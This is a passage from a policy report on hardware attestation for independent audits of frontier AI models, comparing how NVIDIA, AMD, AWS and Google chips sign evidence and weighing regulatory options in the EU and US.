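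A format for reference values doesn't require manufacturers to publish any. Google keeps the values for its TPU machines internal, and AWS holds the measurements of its own boot code constant. NVIDIA publishes values, but when a user on its forum asked how to reproduce the measurements without querying the GPU, the reply didn't include a method.

### Who signs the evidence?

A verifier accepts a chip's signature because the manufacturer has certified the chip's key. If the manufacturer instead certified a key stored on an ordinary computer, it could use that key to sign any statement it liked. The certificates would look valid, the SPDM exchange would follow the rules and the token would have the right format. A common format helps auditors read evidence, but they still have to trust the manufacturer to certify only keys held in real chips.

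NVIDIA could technically falsify evidence about its GPUs as easily as Google could falsify evidence about TPUs. NVIDIA (2026) says that its external roots of trust, which are separate security chips on some of its boards, don't support attestation certificates from anyone else. The identity keys in its switch systems also lead back to an NVIDIA certificate authority. The company's attestation suite includes the verifier, the reference values and the service that reports revoked certificates (NVIDIA).

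NVIDIA and AMD mostly sell their chips to other companies. AWS both designs and operates Trainium, while Google designs TPUs, runs the cloud that hosts them and develops Gemini. The table applies these differences to five possible audits.

| Model and hardware | Developer | Operator | Signer for the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model on NVIDIA GPUs rented from Microsoft | OpenAI | Microsoft | NVIDIA |
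| Claude on AMD GPUs in Anthropic's planned data centres | Anthropic | Anthropic and its partners | AMD, if it provides usable evidence |
| Claude on Trainium2 | Anthropic | AWS | None for the chip; AWS signs for the instance |
| Claude on TPUs in Google Cloud | Anthropic | Google | Google, if it offers evidence to customers |
| Gemini on TPUs | Google | Google | Google |

In the OpenAI example, neither the developer nor the cloud provider can issue a valid certificate for a fake GPU without breaking the hardware's protection or getting help from NVIDIA. If NVIDIA helped one customer cheat, it would risk losing the trust of all of them. But NVIDIA has some stake in the outcome, since an audit that stopped a large customer from releasing a model could reduce NVIDIA's sales.

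AMD's position is less clear because it has financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties give AMD an interest in how its customers' models fare, though they don't give either developer AMD's signing keys. A regulator might reasonably ask a chip company with such investments to let an outsider check its certificates.

AWS is both the operator and the signer for Trainium2, so it could forge an attestation document alone, but Anthropic would need AWS's help to do so. In an audit of Gemini on TPUs, Google could deceive the auditor without involving another company.

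Google would lose far more from a proven forgery than from a bad evaluation. This is a serious reason to trust its records, and probably enough for many cloud customers. But the risk to Google's reputation deters forgery only if someone outside the company could discover it, and the outside checks this requires are missing. When Google holds the keys, the reference values and the machines, a false record might leave no evidence for an outsider to find.

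Requiring signatures from two companies protects against one dishonest company only if both check the component that could change the result. Suppose Intel signs for the CPU and NVIDIA signs for the GPU. Intel's signature shows that the right software sent work to a device with an NVIDIA certificate. If NVIDIA had certified a fake device, Intel's evidence would still be correct, but the score computed on that device could be false.

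An independent signer isn't enough either, because the operator may tamper with the machine. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that researchers attached a device to a server's memory bus and broke the confidentiality of encrypted data while the server was running. AMD doesn't plan a fix, because it considers physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protections. With this method, an operator might obtain the keys for the encrypted session between the driver and the GPU.

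Trainium2's evidence has no outside signer, although the developer can't touch the machine. Evidence from a developer's own NVIDIA cluster does have an outside signer, but the developer can open the servers. A rented NVIDIA machine avoids both problems if the cloud company is willing to keep the developer away from the hardware and has no stake in the result.

### Partial remedies

An independent verifier service, such as Intel Trust Authority, can replace the cloud provider in deciding whether to accept attestation evidence. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced in June 2026 that Intel Trust Authority was generally available for Google Cloud's Confidential Space, which lets several parties combine data without showing it to one another. Customers can have Intel check the environment before they release their encryption keys.

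Intel's verification service is only partly independent of the vendors whose chips it checks. It verifies reports from Intel's own CPUs with TDX. For a GPU, it forwards the evidence to NVIDIA's service and includes NVIDIA's result in its own token. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token for a combined CPU and GPU check. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, but this still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Either way, the auditor has to trust NVIDIA about the GPU. Intel's list of supported accelerators includes no TPU, Trainium or AMD GPU.

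Public logs make it harder for a vendor to show different evidence to different people. In an abstract for an October 2026 conference, published by CHIPS Alliance (2026), engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense propose logging each package in a server's management firmware separately. Vendors now usually sign the whole firmware image as one file. The proposed method would combine the package hashes into a single hash, which could be used to prove that each package belonged to the measured image. An auditor could also identify exactly which package had changed.

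A log of this kind would expose a special firmware version if the vendor had to log every version that a verifier accepts. Vendors could also log every device certificate, which would make it riskier to certify a fake chip. But a log only records what the vendor published, so the auditor would still have to trust that the firmware was harmless and that each certificate belonged to a real chip.

Source review examines what the firmware does. Reviewers can read a vendor's code under a confidentiality agreement, compile it and confirm that its hash matches the published reference value. Caliptra goes further by publishing the root of trust's code and circuit design, and lowRISC, Google and Microsoft have been extending the tests for version 2.2. Review is most useful when it covers the exact version in use, so it has to continue as firmware changes. The auditor still has to trust that the reviewers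 are skilled and that the factory made the chip the vendor described.

In a third-party key ceremony, outside witnesses watch a company create its root key and store it in protected hardware. The company could also divide control of the key so that issuing a certificate required an outside organisation's approval. This would reduce the risk of a secret copy of the key. But the outside organisation would need evidence that each new certificate was for a genuine chip, and that evidence would normally come from the company's own factory.

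A new specification, Device Identity Provisioning, could let an auditor issue its own certificates for devices. Engineers from Google and AMD were due to present it at the same conference. It lets a data-centre operator or tenant give a device an additional identity. The device creates a new key pair and sends a signed request that ties the new key to its original identity and measured firmware. The operator or tenant then issues its own certificate for that key. CHIPS Alliance reports that the method currently uses vendor-defined SPDM messages and that SPDM 1.5 will probably standardise it.

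An auditor in the tenant's role could register a chip once and recognise its new key in later evaluations. If the auditor also inspected the machine in person, the vendor would find it harder to substitute a fake device afterwards. The auditor would still depend on the manufacturer's original certificate at registration, and on firmware that used the new key only for accurate measurements.

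## Should vendor-neutral attestation be required?

Regulators should specify how much proof they need before choosing which attestation standard chips must support. As of early December 2026, no AI safety law or code in Europe or the United States was known to require developers to give outsiders hardware evidence of what they ran. A rule on new chips would take years to cover most machines in use, but the first compulsory audits of frontier developers start in Illinois in 2028. The auditors will have to combine inspections with attestation where chips support it.

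### The law in late 2026

The closest thing to an attestation rule is one line in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories agree to protect unreleased model parameters by "implementing confidential computing as appropriate, using hardware-based, and attested trusted execution environments". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the AI Act.

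This line is meant to prevent theft, and it doesn't require a developer to show the evidence to anyone. The words "as appropriate" also let a developer argue that confidential computing isn't appropriate on a chip that doesn't support it. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes a guide to the Act, notes that the code's security commitment exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can download.

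Attestation would make other parts of the code easier to enforce. Signatories normally have to let independent external evaluators test their models, and they may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. Evaluators have to trust the developer to follow this rule, but a TEE could enforce it. Signatories must also keep an internal registry of every device and location where they store model parameters, which would give an inspector a list to check.

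Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They assess whether the developer substantially complies with the act and whether its internal controls work, and the developer publishes a redacted report.

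Under the same act, a developer's safety framework must cover how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This requirement is aimed at thieves and rogue employees. It wouldn't cover a company that itself decided to test one model and serve another, because that change would be authorised. An Illinois auditor could ask for attestation to rule out such a swap, but the act isn't known to require it.

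In July 2026, neither California nor New York required independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to *United States*, Tam's November 2026 summary of frontier AI rules. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and xAI, includes outside auditing. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no detailed technical standards for auditors. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could draw up an attestation requirement. But Amazon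 and AMD, which design two of the four chip families at issue, did not sign.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require independent audits, and OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include third-party audits, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. That could stop a state such as Illinois from adding its own attestation requirement.

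Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Her new version would also add audits of AI systems that help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so the federal proposals may change again.

### Location checks as a precedent

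The closest US precedent is the Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling AI chips to China. It would require companies to provide evidence about chips after selling them, though it concerns where a chip is rather than what it runs.

The bill will probably become law soon. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last of the congressional leaders involved agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States.

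The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved 42–0 in March 2026 left companies a lot of freedom. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it didn't require location tracking or remote shut-off, counted existing security practices toward compliance, and allowed waivers. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which accepts periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism.

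The same text gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". A similar clause in an attestation law would exempt chips that couldn't attest when the law passed, so Google and AWS would have little reason to change their designs.

An attestation law would probably face the same dispute over feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA representatives told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA hasn't confirmed his account.

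The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s. It also objects that trade associations want companies to validate the technology at global scale before the law takes effect, which would be hard to do without deploying it.

NVIDIA has since introduced location checks for some customers. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies specialising in AI) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) explains that the software collects data such as power use, temperature and network delay. It signs the data with a certificate that each GPU receives during manufacture and sends it to NVIDIA's verification server. US officials can then compare the result with the location on the export licence.

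NVIDIA had announced Fleet Intelligence less than a year earlier as a monitoring tool for customers. The speed of the change suggests that a vendor can meet a new demand quickly if its chips already contain a suitable key. Google may also have part of what it needs. Two people told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracks the location of TPUs in its data centres in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Their account doesn't establish whether the TPU itself signs anything.

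Workload attestation is harder because it also needs isolated memory and protected links, which a software update can't always add. Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when a check fails. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs and a check before a chip could connect. An early draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. An attestation law for audits could include the same prohibition, since a failed check only needs to invalidate the test result.

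### Four ways to write a rule

The table compares four policies. The times are rough estimates, based on how long earlier security features took to reach customers.

| | Accept NVIDIA-only attestation | Common standard on new chips | Stated level of proof | Condition of public purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Tests run on NVIDIA GPUs | Chips sold after a set date | Any chip, with inspections where attestation is missing | Systems that governments buy |
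| Time to take effect | Months | About three years, then gradual replacement | One to two years | The next round of contracts |
| Main cost | Moving models to NVIDIA GPUs | Redesigning chips and their hosts | Repeated audits and inspections | A separate service for governments |
| Effect on competition | Favours NVIDIA | Equal for large vendors, harder for new ones | Small | Favours vendors that already comply |
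| Who could still cheat | The developer, on other machines | A company that both designs the chip and develops the model | The operator, if inspections are weak | The developer, outside the government service |

NVIDIA-only attestation could start soonest and would be sensible for a first trial. As a permanent rule, it would leave out too much of the computing at Google and Anthropic.

**A common standard on new chips** would treat vendors equally but take effect slowly. Caliptra's first chips were expected about two years after its first full specification, and Linux support for AMD's SEV-TIO was still incomplete about three years after AMD set out its goals. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* dates Intel's SGX, an early TEE for CPUs, to 2015, about nine years before NVIDIA's confidential GPUs became generally available. If Congress passed a law in 2027, a start date before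 2030 would probably apply to chips whose designs were already final.

Suppose the rule applied from the start of 2030 and developers kept all their older chips. If a developer's total computing power doubled every year, the older chips would provide half of it after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. If the total grew by 30% a year, their share would be 77%, 59% and 46%. Retiring old chips would reduce that share faster. But the remaining older chips would be as powerful as before, and a single Ironwood pod can probably complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations within two weeks.

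**A stated level of proof** avoids this delay because it applies to the evidence rather than the chip. The regulator would decide who must be unable to falsify a result undetected. For a routine evaluation, that might be the developer's staff. For a model close to a dangerous threshold, it might be any company acting alone, whether the developer, the operator or the chip designer.

For example, if Claude were evaluated on Trainium2 with a well-designed software image and a key that the auditor controls, Anthropic couldn't easily falsify the result without AWS's help, so the evidence could be good enough for a routine evaluation. It would fail the stricter test because AWS could falsify the result alone. Gemini on TPUs would fail both tests today because Google controls all the evidence. Google could meet the requirement by evaluating Gemini on rented NVIDIA GPUs, or by giving an auditor the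 raw evidence and reference values and letting inspectors examine the machines.

Under this policy, an audited hardened platform could count as proof if the audit covered every part that could change the result. NCC Group's 2025 review of Google's platform wouldn't qualify, because the consultants didn't test the TPU hardware. A regulator would need to be strict about this, since a vague standard, such as the EU code's "as appropriate", would let companies approve their own systems.

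Making vendor-neutral attestation **a condition of public purchasing** wouldn't require a new regulator. A House bill introduced in October 2026 would similarly use purchasing to influence AI suppliers, by blocking federal agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese open-weight models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Google aims its TPU 8tx at governments, so the condition would give it a commercial reason to publish the missing attestation details. But a developer could satisfy government buyers with a small separate fleet of chips, and the attestation wouldn't cover any of its other work.

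The level-of-proof policy is the best of the four, mainly because it can cover existing chips and directly addresses the case where one company plays every role. However, it also depends the most on the auditors' skill. A purchasing condition would complement it by rewarding vendors that make audits easier.

### The case for requiring attestation on every chip

A vendor-neutral requirement would treat developers more equally and remove the incentive to move sensitive work off NVIDIA hardware. Some US proposals already define their scope without reference to hardware, so a developer couldn't avoid coverage by switching vendors. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

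Vendor-neutral attestation would also reduce regulators' dependence on NVIDIA. A fault in NVIDIA's firmware or a problem with its certificates could undermine every audit at once. Eastland also reports that in December 2026 senators questioned NVIDIA's chief executive about the company's compliance with export controls. A regulator should hesitate to base all its evidence on one company's signature, although the senators' questions aren't evidence that NVIDIA would falsify an attestation.

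Another reason to act early is that vendors haven't finished designing all the chips that developers have already ordered. A requirement announced now could influence chips that reach data centres around 2030. If regulators wait until those designs are final, vendors can reasonably object that compliance would mean replacing expensive hardware.

Developers would get some benefit too. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to UK Gov Secure AI infrastructure CFI* recommends attested TEEs to the British government as protection against model theft. The consortium exists to promote this technology, so its support isn't surprising. An auditor could use the same technology to protect test questions, so much of the engineering would serve both purposes.

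### The case against

Standards for accelerators are still changing. A rule written around TDISP in 2025 might not have covered the MI455X. A detailed rule could force vendors to support an outdated method alongside a better one. It could also favour the large companies that write the standards, since a new chip company would have to pay for certification before it had many customers.

This is a good reason not to name protocols in a law, but a weaker reason not to regulate at all. A regulator can leave the format of the evidence open and still require that an outsider be able to obtain and check it.

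Installed chips are a more serious problem. Anthropic alone uses more than a million Trainium2 chips. AWS could use software to improve the evidence these chips provide, but it can't add a hardware key to a chip that lacks one. Banning such chips would waste useful hardware, but exempting them would leave a large gap in verification for years. Regulators could require more inspections of exempt chips, which would give developers a reason to replace them.

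The performance objection gets stronger the more computing the rule covers. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 10 to 13% in training, so attesting all the training on a one-gigawatt cluster could use up the equivalent of 100 to 130 megawatts. Developers would have good reason to resist that. The objection is weak if the rule covers only safety evaluations, because they use a tiny part of a developer's computing and the same tests found inference losses of only about 1 to 3%.

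### Physical access and false assurance

The strongest argument against requiring vendor-neutral attestation is that people may trust the evidence more than they should. Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server can defeat current trusted execution environments (TEEs), so regulators can't rely on attestation alone when the company under audit controls the building.

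Vendors mostly respond that their products aren't meant to stop this threat. AMD gives that as its reason for not planning a fix, and NVIDIA's threat model has a similar exclusion. These answers don't help an auditor who suspects the operator.

Other descriptions of the technology can be misleading. RAND's overview of confidential computing repeats a claim by Vaultody, a digital-asset custody company, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". An official who believed that claim might decide that inspections were unnecessary.

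Attestation and inspection can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An inspector can look for unauthorised equipment, check seals and compare the machines on site with the certificates in the attestation evidence. Attestation provides a record of software between visits, which an inspector can't get by looking at a server.

Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because a company could otherwise move incriminating objects before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal experience and presents the post as a quick reading of the bill, but the argument doesn't depend on legal expertise. It also applies to someone who tampers with a server for one evaluation and then restores it.

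For an important evaluation, an auditor could avoid much of this risk by running the test on a neutral company's machines, which the developer can't access. This wouldn't work for everyday serving, which needs far more hardware. Inspectors could visit only a sample of the serving sites, and the auditor would have to accept a higher risk.

### What people can check without attestation

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period but answer to an outside body. The EU code doesn't require external evaluators to be embedded, but it does indicate what they need. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most kinds of systemic risk. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get access to the model's internal reasoning and to a version with the fewest safety restrictions.

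An evaluator on site can talk to staff, ask why a cluster is busy and come across a model that the developer hasn't declared. Attestation can't do this, because it covers only machines that take part. But an evaluator has to rely on the developer's own software to see which weights a server has loaded, while an attested server could provide independent evidence.

Qualified evaluators may also be scarce. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each model and could take another 30. It would test the model directly on whatever chips it had access to, but would still need a way to confirm that the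 developer later released the same model.

On-site audits are easier to repeat across many companies. Auditors can count accelerators and compare the total with purchase records and electricity use, which would help reveal machines the developer left off its inventory. This method works equally well for NVIDIA GPUs and TPUs. But audits can't show what ran on the machines, and an annual visit leaves plenty of time for undeclared work.

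**Re-running sampled work** tests whether the developer's records are true. The developer logs its jobs, including the model, inputs and results. An auditor picks some of these jobs at random and repeats them on hardware the developer doesn't control.

Suppose a log lists 10,000 jobs and 1% of the entries are false. A random sample of 300 entries has about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one entry is false, the chance falls to 3%. Sampling is therefore good at catching routine misreporting, such as regularly serving a different model, but it would probably miss one secret test. Sampling also can't catch a job that the developer never logged.

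The auditor would need the same kind of chip as the developer, because rounding differences between chips can change the results. That used to be a particular problem for TPUs, since only Google operated them. Google now lets some customers install TPUs in their own data centres, so an auditor or government laboratory might be able to run its own. Either would still need access to the weights and would have to protect them as carefully as the developer does.

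Attestation is better than human inspection at identifying the exact program that ran, but worse at finding work that a company has hidden. Regulators should therefore use attestation to reduce the number of inspections, not to replace them.

### What to require first

Before regulating chip design, lawmakers could require vendors to publish what an auditor needs to check existing evidence: certificates, reference values, and a documented way to obtain the raw evidence and pass it to someone else. Where a chip or its host already signs evidence, this doesn't require new silicon. Google could publish reference values for its TPU machines, and AMD could do the same for the MI455X. AWS would first have to measure the boot code and hypervisor, which its attestation document leaves out.

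A state such as Illinois may not be able to regulate chip makers directly, but it could make developers responsible for obtaining this information. Large customers are in a good position to demand it. AWS, for example, would have a strong reason to cooperate with Anthropic, given the size of their contract.

If lawmakers acted in 2027, auditors could have this evidence in time for the first Illinois audits. They would soon learn which chips still couldn't provide adequate proof, and why. Lawmakers could then write a narrower design requirement for later chips. For example, they could require each accelerator to isolate its memory from the host and sign the settings that protect its links.
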